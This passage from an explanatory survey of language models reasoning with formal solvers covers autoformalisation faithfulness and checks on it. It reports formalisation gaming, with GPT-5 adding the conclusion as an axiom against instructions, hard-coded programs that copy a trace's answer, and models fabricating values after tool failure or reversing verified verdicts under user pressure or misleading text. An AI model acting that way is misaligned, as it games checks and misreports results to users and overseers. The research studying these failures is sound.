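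OpenAI shows users only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the model may have found the missing fact in some of the last 29 cases even if the summary doesn't mention it. GPT-5.5 also did much of the sorting itself, with only limited checks by hand. Still, the 21 false explanations show that a correct verdict is weak evidence of a correct deduction. The 34 correct explanations are impressive, because a model is very unlikely to pick out the one missing fact by luck when a proof needs about 3,190 facts.

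DeepSeek's full traces were available, and they were worse. Only 11% of those behind its 91 correct rejections mentioned the missing fact.

#### The same drift in newer models

In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) found a similar drift in models released after GPT-5.5. They gave eight models about 200,000 tokens of text, including the reference lists of scientific papers, and asked whether a chain of citations connects two papers. The task is like following `supervises` facts to work out who is above whom, except that the chain may run in either direction.

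When the chain contained 16 or 32 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and three Qwen3.5 models answered "no" to almost every question. Two Gemini models also leaned towards "no", while Gemini 3.8 Flash leaned towards "yes". In PROLONG, one missing fact is enough to justify a "no", but in this task "no" is the harder answer to justify because the model has to rule out every possible path. The drift towards "no" therefore doesn't depend on "no" being easier to prove.

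A second experiment supports the idea that models stop searching too early. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 68% when it had to choose which of four papers was connected to a given paper. Tran and Saparov then added a fifth option, that none of them was connected, which was never correct. Luna chose it 85 times out of 100, its score fell to 14%, and it wrote roughly half as many tokens. The smallest Qwen3.5 model behaved similarly, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still scored 97%.

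Raising the reasoning effort from low to high improved Luna's score from 38% to 48% across all three kinds of question in the study, using eight times as many output tokens. The other two models in that comparison showed no reliable gain.

Models have improved since then, at least at finding information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 96.3% on a retrieval test with 512,000 to one million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model should therefore overlook fewer facts, but none of the listed tests measures how accuracy changes with the depth of a deduction.

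### Training a model to imitate the interpreter

A developer could also train a model to do the interpreter's work. *ProtoReasoning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict what SWI-Prolog would print when it ran a given Prolog program. The researchers hoped that practice on formal problems would also improve the model's reasoning in ordinary language.

Language models created the training data by turning reasoning problems into Prolog programs and writing harder variants. SWI-Prolog then ran each program to get the correct output. A program that mistranslated the original problem did little harm, because the right answer was whatever the program returned. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the written reasoning. The researchers removed problems that the model always or never solved, which left 4,196 Prolog problems. They added 2,424 planning problems in PDDL, a formal language for describing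 actions and goals.

Their model had 150 billion parameters, of which 15 billion were active at a time. Adding the formal problems to its ordinary training data changed its scores as follows:

| Test | Ordinary data | With Prolog and PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Enigmata-Eval, logic puzzles | 37.3% | 42.0% |
| Planning | 46.7% | 53.0% |
| Nexus-Hard, calling software functions | 53.1% | 59.5% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 82.7% | 86.7% |
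| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 72.0% | 73.0% |

These gains come from both kinds of data together, so they don't show what Prolog contributed. A smaller experiment does. The researchers took 453 logic puzzles and trained one copy of the model on Prolog versions and another on the original prose, then tested both on puzzles in prose:

| Training | Same puzzles, in prose | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|
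| Ordinary data only | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| With Prolog versions | 54.2% | 44.1% |
| With prose versions | 58.1% | 45.0% |
| With Prolog versions but no written reasoning | 41.9% | 39.6% |

Training on Prolog also helped with problems in prose, but training on prose worked slightly better. Prolog's main advantage is that an interpreter can supply the answers, so developers can generate new problems without having people solve them. Most of the gain disappeared without the written reasoning. None of these tests varied the depth of the deduction, so they don't show whether such training would help on PROLONG's larger programs.

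### Letting the model run code

Having an interpreter run a program helps a model much more than writing the program does. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 40 kinds of computational problem, such as arithmetic and finding paths through graphs. The models scored 17.2% when they reasoned in prose and 17.4% when they wrote a Python program and worked through it themselves. When a Python interpreter ran the same programs, the score rose to 48.8%.

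In 33.1% of cases, Python got the right answer from a program that the model had traced incorrectly. The model was right and Python wrong in only 1.6%. Having a model answer by itself when its code fails will therefore solve few more problems. The six models tested, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were fairly weak, so current models would score higher. But a smaller test of stronger models showed broadly the same pattern.

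*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests two models newer than GPT-5.5 on a task that hides a formula made of many short terms. The model sees the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and must work out how the known terms affect each row before it can find the next term. With 255 known terms, that takes up to 8,160 simple checks, but finding the next term afterwards is no harder than with 15 known terms.

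| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Koplow and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from writing the program or running it. They let two small Qwen3 models solve one step with code, then asked them to solve the next step with the working program still in context but without being able to run it. Accuracy was at most 0.4%, even with three chances to revise.

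Other tests show large gains from tools. On the combinatorial problems in *MathConstraint* (2026), access to code raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 18.5% to 70.5%. About 60% of the model's code used simple loops that try every possibility, and it usually didn't call a logic solver. In *AutoformBench* (2026), two models solved between 36 and 45 of 72 advanced mathematics problems when they could run Lean, but only one and four when they couldn't. In *The Endless Exam* (2026), code and web access raised even GPT-6 Astra's score for constructing mathematical objects from 91.9 to 143.2.

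### Dividing the work

When the rules are already in a formal language, these results give little reason to let the model do the deduction. The interpreter is faster and cheaper to run, and it doesn't miss facts. The software around the model should pass the program directly to the interpreter, because copying out a 62,000-token PROLONG program would use almost all of the model's output limit and could introduce errors.

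Using an interpreter for the deduction is harder when the rules are in English, because the model then has to write the program. Even the best coding agent on DatalogBench got some programs wrong. For a short argument with a few rules, a strong model's own deduction may be more reliable than its translation of the rules into code.

If no interpreter is available while the model reasons, a developer can still ask for evidence that software can check later. For a provable query, the model can list its proof steps. For an unprovable query, like those in PROLONG, it can name the missing fact. Software can then add that fact to the logic program and rerun the query. If the query still fails, the explanation was wrong or incomplete, even if the verdict was right.

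## Does the formal version say what the original text says?

The formal version doesn't always match the meaning of the original text, and a checker can't detect a mismatch because its input doesn't include the original. Models that write the translation and the proof together seem to distort the text only rarely to make the proof pass. But when GPT-5 had to prove a conclusion from a translation it had already finished, it added an axiom in about 12% of runs, and more than half of these axioms stated the conclusion itself. Every method for catching such errors misses some, partly because people often disagree about what a text means.

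### How a translation goes wrong

Suppose a model writes the five-line program about Ana, Ben and Cai, but changes or adds one line:

| Error | Faulty line | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped arguments | `may_read(Y,X) :- above(X,Y).` | Cai may read Ana's file, but Ana may not read Cai's |
| Dropped condition | `above(X,Z) :- supervises(X,Y).` | Anyone who supervises somebody may read every file |
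| Invented fact | `supervises(ana,dan).` | Ana may read the file of Dan, whom the text never mentions |
| Conclusion as a fact | `may_read(ana,cai).` | Ana may read Cai's file even if nobody supervises anybody |

Prolog loads all four versions with at most a warning about an unused variable, and each answer follows from the program. Asking whether Ana may read Cai's file would reveal only the swapped arguments, because the other three versions still answer that question correctly.

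In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut sort translation errors into four groups:

- **Mistranslation** changes what a sentence means. Besides swapped arguments, it includes "some" for "all", "and" for "if", a reversed implication, a missing "not", and the wrong relation or person.
- **Omission** leaves out a premise or one of its conditions.
- **Fabrication** adds an axiom that the text doesn't support, such as an invented fact or the conclusion.
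- **Contradiction** produces axioms that can't all be true, from which anything follows.

Most of the mistranslation types come from earlier research on single sentences, including a study of 604,000 of students' faulty translations. The others matter when several statements have to support a conclusion.

A program made only of Horn clauses like these can't contradict itself, but a set of Lean axioms can. Lin and colleagues give an example in which *y* is 15 when *x* is 24, and the task is to find *x* when *y* is 3. The translation used one *y* for both situations, so *y* had to equal 15 and 3 at once. Lean accepted proofs that the answer is 576 and that it is 1,200, although the right answer is 600.

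### Do models mistranslate to get a proof?

Kim and colleagues asked whether models make these errors when the errors help them. They call this formalisation gaming, and define it as an unfaithful translation that lets a proof compile when a faithful translation would not. The definition doesn't require intent, so accidentally swapping two names counts as gaming if it gets the proof accepted.

They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a set of multi-step reasoning problems. The models had to declare the relations, write the premises as Lean axioms, and prove either the conclusion or its negation. There were four conditions:

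- **Free:** the model decides whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain.
- **Directed:** the model must prove the conclusion true in one run and false in another, or report failure.
- **Nudged:** this is the same, but the prompt also warns that a literal translation may not be enough, and it no longer contains an example of reporting failure.
- **Two-stage:** the model writes the axioms and the theorem first. A second call then receives them, along with the original text, and may add only the proof.

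In the three single-pass conditions, between 87% and 99% of the files compiled. The models didn't seem to force proofs. In the free condition, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were right. When GPT-5 had to prove the FOLIO conclusions true, it reported failure on 65.7% of them, close to the 64.5% that were false or uncertain. The nudge lowered the reported failure rate only to 61.7%.

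Claude Opus 4.5 then judged the translations behind 124 wrong answers and found 95 of them faithful. A valid proof from a faithful translation can't give a wrong answer, so in each case either the judge missed an error or the dataset was wrong. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) audited the part of FOLIO that Kim and colleagues used. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, they report that 8.4% of the answer labels and 42.5% of the reference formulas were wrong. In one FOLIO story, one premise states that James works in the lab and the next states that he doesn't.

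The nudge may have had some effect. The judge attributed 17 of the 49 wrong answers in the nudged condition to unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two conditions. These numbers are small, and Kim and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of systematic gaming when a model does everything in one pass.

#### Separating translation from proof

The two-stage version did worse. Accuracy fell to between 59% and 76%, depending on the model and dataset, and GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, although the prompt told it not to change them. The judge classified 105 of these cases:

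| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge that the text doesn't state | 17 |
| An invented claim | 13 |
| An axiom that creates a contradiction | 12 |
| Other, including two faithful additions | 4 |

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mostly when it got stuck. On problems where it did so in only some runs, those runs took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the others.

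DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two runs, but it made errors in the translation. In one FOLIO problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics, which took place there. GPT-5 used separate relations for winning in a place and winning at an event, couldn't connect them, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning trace includes the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial".

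GPT-5's additions are easy to prevent. The lock was only an instruction, but software could enforce it by inserting the new proof into the original file. That wouldn't help with DeepSeek-R1's translation, which was in the file before the proof began.

#### What the study could have missed

A translation went to the judge if the answer was wrong, if the model had proved both answers to a problem, or if the axioms changed between stages. A right answer in the free condition would not be flagged this way, so a model could enter a true conclusion as an axiom and be counted as correct. Kim and colleagues also sampled right answers for review, but they report no error rate for them. The rate probably isn't zero, because on problems where a model had proved both answers, the judge found that at least 11 translations used to prove the right one were unfaithful.

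The judge makes mistakes too. It missed DeepSeek-R1's trick with the medals and a case where the same model turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. In a manual check of 50 cases, it overlooked six errors and flagged some correct translations. The definition of gaming is hard to apply because it depends on whether a faithful translation would have led to a proof, and the researchers had no definitive translation for comparison. Their results make blatant gaming in a single pass unlikely, but subtle gaming could be more common than they found.

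### Translating back into English

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, check a translation without needing a correct one for comparison:

1. A model translates a rule into a formula.
2. A fresh call, which sees only the formula, translates it back into English.
3. Another fresh call translates that English into a second formula.
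4. A solver looks for a situation in which the two formulas disagree. If none exists, they are equivalent and the rule passes.

If the formulas differ, a model decides which of the three translations went wrong first. The system redoes that translation and any later ones, up to three times.

The test can miss errors made in step 1. Suppose the policy on reading files ended with "unless the file is sealed", and the model dropped those words in step 1. An accurate step 2 would describe the formula without the exception, an accurate step 3 would reproduce that formula, and the rule would pass. If steps 2 and 3 were perfect, every translation would pass, however wrong it was. Amrollahi and colleagues recognise that the test misses errors shared by both formulas, so they also had a small language model compare the original rule with the English from step 2. They counted a rule as having drifted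 if this model classed the two texts as contradictory or unrelated.

They tested 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. The models received a fixed vocabulary of relations, so they didn't have to invent any:

| Rules and model | Passed at first | Passed after repair | Drift among passes | Drift among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
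| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

Rules that failed drifted more often in all four rows, so the test is somewhat informative. But the higher pass rates after repair don't mean the translations improved by the same amount. For Claude on traffic rules, about three quarters of the repairs began at step 2 or 3, which left the original formula unchanged.

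A small human check suggests that many failures are false alarms. One of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing the test results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, but so were eight of the 11 that had failed. The four unfaithful formulas each had a minor error. The sample is so small that the difference in pass rate between faithful and unfaithful formulas could be due to chance.

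Repair never fixed 26 of the rules. Some needed a relation that the vocabulary lacked. Others combined "and" with "or", suspended a duty under some condition, or set a limit that depended on something else. Exceptions were a particular problem because step 2 tended to turn them into positive statements, which step 3 then translated with the opposite meaning.

### Comparing translations and answers

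Another approach is to translate the same text several times and compare the results. In the two-stage experiment, "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a solver to find a situation where two translations disagree, then asks a model which translation fits the text. But a solver can compare formulas only once their names have been matched, and software can't yet do that reliably. Several translations can also share the same misreading.

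Lin and colleagues compare answers instead, flagging a statement if Lean accepts two answers to a problem that has only one. They applied this test to statements from three open translation models with 7 to 32 billion parameters:

| Problems | Statements with an accepted proof | Statements flagged as wrong | Flagged share of those with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50.8% | 4.7% | 9% |
| AMC 2023 | 38.4% | 4.7% | 12% |
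| AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 11.7% | 49% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.3% | 12.2% | 60% |
| AIME 2026 | 14.3% | 5.2% | 36% |

These are all competition mathematics problems, and the AIME ones are the hardest. Lin and colleagues take the last column as a sign that the translation models struggle with complex problems. This explains part of the rise, since the share of all statements flagged was roughly twice as high on AIME as on MATH-500. But the last column rises much more than that, probably because the small provers could rarely prove a faithful AIME statement, while a broken one is often easy to prove. One broken statement was about the quotient when *x*⁶ − 3 is divided by *x* + 1, but it put no limit on the remainder, so any quotient works because the remainder can make up the difference.

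A proof from such a system is therefore weakest as evidence on hard problems, where users most need help. On AIME 2025, most of the formal statements with a proof were wrong, and the test doesn't catch every error.

Developers can also test a translator by giving it errors on purpose. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish and colleagues altered 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning to make them invalid, then checked whether the Lean translations became false too. All four systems trained specifically for translation often turned invalid steps into provable statements. Those that translated valid steps better did this more often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, made this mistake much less often.

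One step involved a number *x* with 3ˣ = 5. The original, correct step contained the number 45, and the system translated *x* as a real number. When the researchers made the step false by changing 45 to 51, the system translated *x* as a natural number instead. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise became impossible and the false claim became provable.

A translator that fails this test is unfaithful, but one that passes may be unfaithful too. Cornish and colleagues point out that a system could get a perfect score by translating every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid one as 0 = 1, which would discard everything in the text.

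### Asking another model

A language model can compare a translation directly with the text. Lin and colleagues gave two models 225 statements that their test had flagged, without telling the models about the flags. GPT-6 Astra judged 17 of them faithful, and Gemini 3.7 Flash judged 37 faithful, including the same 17. Both models changed their minds about those 17 after learning that Lean had accepted two answers. GPT-6 Astra, the better judge, therefore missed about 8% of statements known to be wrong. The experiment included no correct statements, so it doesn't measure how often the models reject correct ones.

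Brunello and colleagues measured false alarms in their FOLIO audit and found that the model Gemma 4 rejected only about 3% of correct formulas. Human reviewers who checked only the formulas a model had flagged could bring the dataset to 90% accuracy after reading fewer than 20% of its entries, compared with more than 76% without the flags. A model judge therefore seems more useful for deciding what a person should check than for approving translations by itself.

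### When the text leaves something unsaid

All these methods assume that the text has a definite meaning to preserve. Brunello and colleagues call a sentence ambiguous if it has several defensible translations that aren't equivalent, even with the vocabulary fixed. They found that 17.8% of the FOLIO sentences they reviewed were ambiguous, as were 51 of 100 from MALLS, a dataset generated by GPT-4. The two reviewers initially disagreed on this judgment for about one in ten FOLIO sentences.

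A sentence can also have several correct translations because the translator chooses the vocabulary. The same team's survey gives the example "Every student passed some exam." A translator could treat passing as a relation between a student and an exam, as a single property of the student, or as getting a sufficient grade. All three can be correct, but only the last allows conclusions about grades. Whether a formula is faithful therefore depends on what its symbols mean and what background knowledge it assumes.

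Sometimes a literal translation is wrong because the text omits something obvious. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The faithful Lean version adds the unstated condition that the set isn't empty. Without that condition the statement is false, since the empty set is compact and a function on it has no values. A checker that rejected every premise missing from the text would reject this correct translation.

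Some benchmarks now account for this. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) uses 227 textbook statements and allows for more than one correct Lean version of each. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, compare 460 pairs of statements phrase by phrase and state the context and assumptions behind each judgement.

The medals problem also needs an unstated premise, that a country that wins the most medals in the place that hosts the Games wins the most at the Games. Nearly any reader would accept this, and FOLIO labels the conclusion true. GPT-5's proof was illegitimate because it added the conclusion as a premise instead of this rule. Some of the 17 pieces of common knowledge that GPT-5 added elsewhere may have been reasonable, although the judge counted them all as unfaithful.

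#### How many assumptions are allowed?

*Know Your Limits* relabelled 400 examples from a dataset of confidentiality agreements, using strict logic instead of ordinary legal interpretation. In 71 of them, a statement that had counted as following from the contract no longer did. For example, one contract covered all information disclosed, whatever its form. The statement that this may include spoken information became "neutral", because the contract doesn't specify that speech is a form of disclosure. The two annotators had written guidelines and training in formal reasoning, but they still disagreed on 19% of the labels.

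Models tend to assume too much. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the contracts directly, in 20.3% of its verdicts it treated a statement as following from the contract when the statement was neutral under strict logic. When it translated the contract into logic and a solver gave the verdict, the rate fell to 3.9%. But the translations also sometimes contained unsupported assumptions. When translating a clause about returning materials on request, one model added axioms about permissions and about which duties outlast the contract.

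A model asked to support a particular answer can often find premises for it, so finding a connecting premise is weak evidence that an argument is good. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) studies arguments with unstated premises. Its model generated both helpful premises, which link an argument to its claim, and unhelpful ones, which make the argument contradict the claim or leave it open. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) gives the model the verdict in advance, then asks for steps that lead to it.

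A practical precaution is to list added premises separately from those in the text, as VeriCoT does. Software can then remove the text's own premises and run the proof again. If the conclusion still follows, the added premises are enough to prove it on their own. This test would catch the added fact `may_read(ana,cai)`, but not the rule about host cities, which proves nothing without the facts about Tokyo. It would also miss an invented rule that connects the text to the desired answer, so someone still has to judge whether each addition is acceptable.

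*Know Your Limits* suggests keeping that job small. A solver would start from what the contract states and find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict. A lawyer would then decide whether to accept them. In the example about spoken information, the lawyer would decide only whether telling someone information counts as disclosing it. The researchers haven't yet tested this with lawyers.

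## Does the program do the reasoning, or only record an answer reached in prose?

Most programs do the reasoning, but the model has often done it already in prose. In the most detailed study, 85% of reasoning traces contained some of the work meant for the solver, and most of the programs then did that work again. About 9% of programs took all or part of the answer from the trace. A model can also report a different result from the one the solver found.

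The five-line program from the first section and a program containing only the fact `may_read(ana,cai)` both give the answer that Ana may read Cai's file. A grader checking only the output would give them the same score. But if Ben stops supervising Cai and someone deletes the supervision fact, the five-line program answers no, while the one-line program still answers yes. The one-line program also contains no reasoning to inspect, because the argument for the answer exists only in the prose.

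### How much solving happens in the trace

Amonkar and colleagues use the term "solver-like behaviour" for any part of a trace that assigns, tests or rules out values for the problem's unknowns. Restating the problem or planning the code doesn't count. In one of their examples, GPT-OSS-120B had to find half an hour when three people could all meet. In its trace, the model went through their calendars and found that only 9:00 to 9:30 would work. It then wrote a program that searched the whole day and found the same half hour.

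The researchers collected 2,000 traces and programs from GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They needed complete traces, which ruled out Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. The models worked on 100 problems from each of four datasets:

- **Calendar Scheduling:** find a time when everyone is free.
- **Meeting Planning:** visit as many friends as possible around a city, allowing for travel time.
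- **ZebraLogic:** solve a logic-grid puzzle.
- **BlocksWorld:** rearrange stacks of blocks.

GPT-OSS and Qwen wrote two programs for every problem, one in Python and one in a declarative language, which describes what counts as a solution and leaves the search to a solver. The declarative language was PDDL for BlocksWorld and Z3's Python interface for the rest. DeepSeek used only one language per dataset. Another model, Gemma 4, labelled each paragraph of the traces, and its labels matched a human's on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

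Solver-like behaviour took up 24% of all reasoning tokens, even though the Python and Z3 prompts told the models to let the program solve the problem. In 77% of traces, the solver-like paragraphs contained a complete answer. On Meeting Planning, these paragraphs grew from about 3,900 tokens per trace for the smallest third of problems to about 11,000 for the largest third, where using a solver would have saved the most work.

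Among attempts at the same problem, traces with more solver-like behaviour were not noticeably more likely to lead to a correct program. Programs crashed more often when the trace had no such behaviour (25% compared with 12%), so working through an example may help a model write code that runs.

In an earlier paper, *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning models do this because they learn in training to reach solutions, and keep doing so when a prompt asks only for a formalisation. They read 160 traces by hand and found that fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's and fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's were mainly about the code. Rewards can also encourage the habit. Of the models that Mellgren and colleagues trained with rewards, the most accurate reasoned in prose and used Prolog mainly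 to output the result.

### Programs that take their answer from the trace

Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 used the trace's answer in one of three ways:

| Type of program | Example | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded: prints the answer without computing it | The single fact `may_read(ana,cai)` | 47 |
| Partly fixed: computes the answer but contains decisions made in the trace | The fact `above(ana,cai)` with the reading rule | 88 |
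| Steered: searches in a way chosen to return the trace's answer | A search that tries friends in the order chosen in the trace | 28 |

Nearly all the rest were independent, meaning that they searched for the answer under all the problem's constraints.

The 9% figure combines results that differ widely between models and tasks. GPT-OSS wrote 40 of the 47 hard-coded programs while solving Meeting Planning in Python. Most of the steered programs were also Python programs for Meeting Planning. On Calendar Scheduling, almost every program that ran was independent.

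It is sometimes harmless for the model to do part of the reasoning before it writes the program. For example, PDDL can't express certain numerical constraints in BlocksWorld, so the model has to work out their consequences first.

#### When the trace is wrong

The type of program matters most when the answer in the trace is wrong:

| Type of program | Cases with a wrong answer in the trace | Correct programs |
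|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | 19 | 0 |
| Partly fixed | 13 | 1 |
| Steered | 2 | 2 |
| Independent | 84 | 27 (32%) |

The hard-coded programs could only score zero, because the wrong answer was written into them. The independent programs, which ran a real search, corrected the trace's mistake about a third of the time, but 37 of the 84 printed the same wrong answer as the trace.

Those 37 programs may have repeated a misreading of the problem. If a model misreads a 90-minute meeting as lasting 60 minutes, it will probably use 60 in both the prose and the program, and the solver will then search correctly, but for a meeting of the wrong length. Amonkar and colleagues also acknowledge that their judge may have missed subtle copying in some of these programs.

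The 32% may be slightly too high because, on Meeting Planning, the judge sometimes combined two tentative plans from a trace into one answer. It could have recorded a wrong answer where the trace had a right one, making the program seem to correct a mistake the model never made.

Wrong answers were fairly rare in the traces, making up 2% of the checkable complete answers for DeepSeek, 11% for Qwen and 13% for GPT-OSS. When the trace was right, at least 93% of the programs of each type were right too. A user may therefore believe that a solver found the answer when only the model's prose supports it.

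### Hiding the values

Amonkar and colleagues tried three ways to stop models from solving problems in the trace. The simplest was a warning that showed an example of the unwanted reasoning next to an acceptable version. They tested two wordings, and each reduced the share of solver-like reasoning in the traces by about a quarter without changing accuracy. On Meeting Planning, the number of hard-coded programs from GPT-OSS fell from 40 to 0 with the first wording and to 1 with the second. But the number of programs that fixed part of the answer in advance rose from 11 to 15 with the first wording and fell to 7 with the second, so the model sometimes wrote a proper program around a decision it had already made.

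They also put five problems in each prompt and asked for five separate programs. Solver-like tokens per problem fell by 62%, but the rest of the reasoning shrank by nearly as much, and accuracy fell by about six points.

Replacing the problem's values with placeholders worked far better. In one calendar problem, the model learned only that Person2 was busy on Day1 from T3 to T2 and from T4 to T6. The numbers were in random order, so T3 could be earlier than T2. The model wrote its program using these names:

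```
busy = {"Person2": {"Day1": [("T3","T2"), ("T4","T6")]}}
```

The researchers' software supplied the real names and times only when the program ran.

A model can't rule out a meeting at 10:00 if it doesn't know when anyone is busy. It can still describe the problem's structure, such as the rule that a meeting must not overlap with a busy period, and the program needs nothing more from the model. Warning the model not to solve the problem itself is weaker, because the values stay in the prompt and the model can still use them.

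With placeholders, solver-like tokens fell by 97%, from 2,820 to 78 per problem. On the same problems, the two warnings had cut them by 32% and 18%. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS on Meeting Planning in Python, from 66% to 82%. For 13 of the 28 problems it newly got right, the earlier program had used the trace's answer.

With placeholders, GPT-OSS's reasoning used 31% fewer tokens, but Qwen's used 54% more. In the longest traces that the researchers read, Qwen's reasoning covered cases that the hidden values might produce, such as a busy period that ends at midnight.

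The researchers tested placeholders only with GPT-OSS and Qwen, on Calendar Scheduling and Meeting Planning. The method needs a problem whose answer depends on the hidden values. Renaming Ana, Ben and Cai as Person1, Person2 and Person3 would not help, because the problem would still show who supervises whom. A developer would instead have to withhold the facts and ask only for the rules. DatalogBench's held-out datasets have a similar effect, because a hard-coded answer would almost always fail on them.

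### Why Python encourages it

On Meeting Planning, solver-like behaviour made up 38% of the average trace when the model wrote Python, but only 18% when it wrote Z3. The gap was six points on Calendar Scheduling and three on ZebraLogic. On BlocksWorld, the share was 16 points higher with Python than with PDDL. Part of that gap may be because the PDDL prompt included a reference file describing the start and goal.

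This is probably because a Python program has to contain the search. For Meeting Planning in Z3, the model states the travel times and when each friend is available, and the solver chooses the order of visits. In Python, the model has to write code that tries different orders, unless it chooses a good order in the trace. Finding a free slot in a few calendars takes only a simple loop, so the choice of language matters less there.

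The study didn't include Prolog or Datalog. Their interpreters search for the answer, as Z3 does, so the two languages may be closer to Z3 than to Python. But a declarative language helps only if the model can write it. On Meeting Planning, 71 of Qwen's 100 Z3 programs produced no output. Most of its failed Z3 programs called functions that don't exist.

### Reporting what the solver found

A solver's output often has to be translated back into ordinary language. For example, when Z3 tests whether Ana may read Cai's file, "unsat" means yes. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, call this step "narration". A narration gap exists because the solver's certificate covers its verdict but not the sentence the model writes for the user.

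Five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters were given small logical formulas, each with its correct verdict. Under neutral conditions, the models reported the verdicts almost perfectly. Only Llama-3.1-8B reversed any, in 4 of 240 cases.

The models were less reliable when the user insisted on the opposite answer. Llama then contradicted the verified verdict 62% of the time, Qwen-2.5-14B 23% and Gemma-3-12B 17%, while gpt-oss-20B never did. DeepSeek-R1-8B tried to re-solve the formulas itself and ran out of time. Deliberately misleading text in the material also reversed the models' conclusions in 61% of cases, or 14% when the prompt warned them.

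These are small models, and Huang and Deng didn't test any of the leading ones, but their remedy doesn't depend on the model. When the verdict determines the answer, a conventional program can convert "unsat" to "yes" and show that to the user, so the model can still write an explanation without being able to change the answer.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar reason to give the last step to a program. The researchers asked 12 open models to fill in a structured record, such as a marking rubric, and then give the result that followed from it. They then edited the record and asked for the result again. On three of four datasets, the share of cases in which the result fitted the record was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower when it had to fit both before and after the edit than when it only had to fit before.

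Stronger instructions to follow the record had mixed effects. When the model instead passed the record to a program that calculated the result, the gap usually fell below three points. The drop is partly automatic, because the program calculates its result from the input it receives. The remaining errors came from models that passed on something other than the edited record.

#### Ignored results and failed calls

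Models also override a tool's output without any pressure from a user. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open models that run Python code while solving mathematics problems. Another language model checked more than 32,000 solutions for conflicts between a model's own reasoning and the output of its code. These conflicts appeared in 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, and the model followed its own reasoning over the code's output in more than half of the conflicts.

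In one problem, the code correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18. Ignored correct results accounted for at least 15% of the errors in every combination of model and dataset that Xu and colleagues examined. But a model shouldn't accept every result, because the code may be wrong. The researchers therefore told models to accept the output if they had been confident when writing the code, and otherwise to reconsider. This raised average accuracy by 4 to 7.5 points.

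A tool may also return nothing useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on looking up values such as bank balances with tools that always failed. In the main test, the model gave an unsupported value or a false reason for having none in 14.1% of cases. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error and 45.3% when it reported success but blacked out the value. Requiring the model to state first whether the lookup had worked reduced the overall rate to 0.87%.

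The experiment didn't involve solvers, but solvers can fail in similar ways. If Z3 runs out of time, the surrounding software should tell the model explicitly that Z3 timed out instead of passing on an empty result.

### Verdicts that the solver didn't give

The legal study *Know Your Limits* compared the verdicts of five models with a solver's. Each model translated a contract clause and a statement about it into logic, and the solver, Z3, then classified the statement as following from the contract, contradicting it or "neutral". The researchers also asked each model to classify the statement by running the solver on the formulas.

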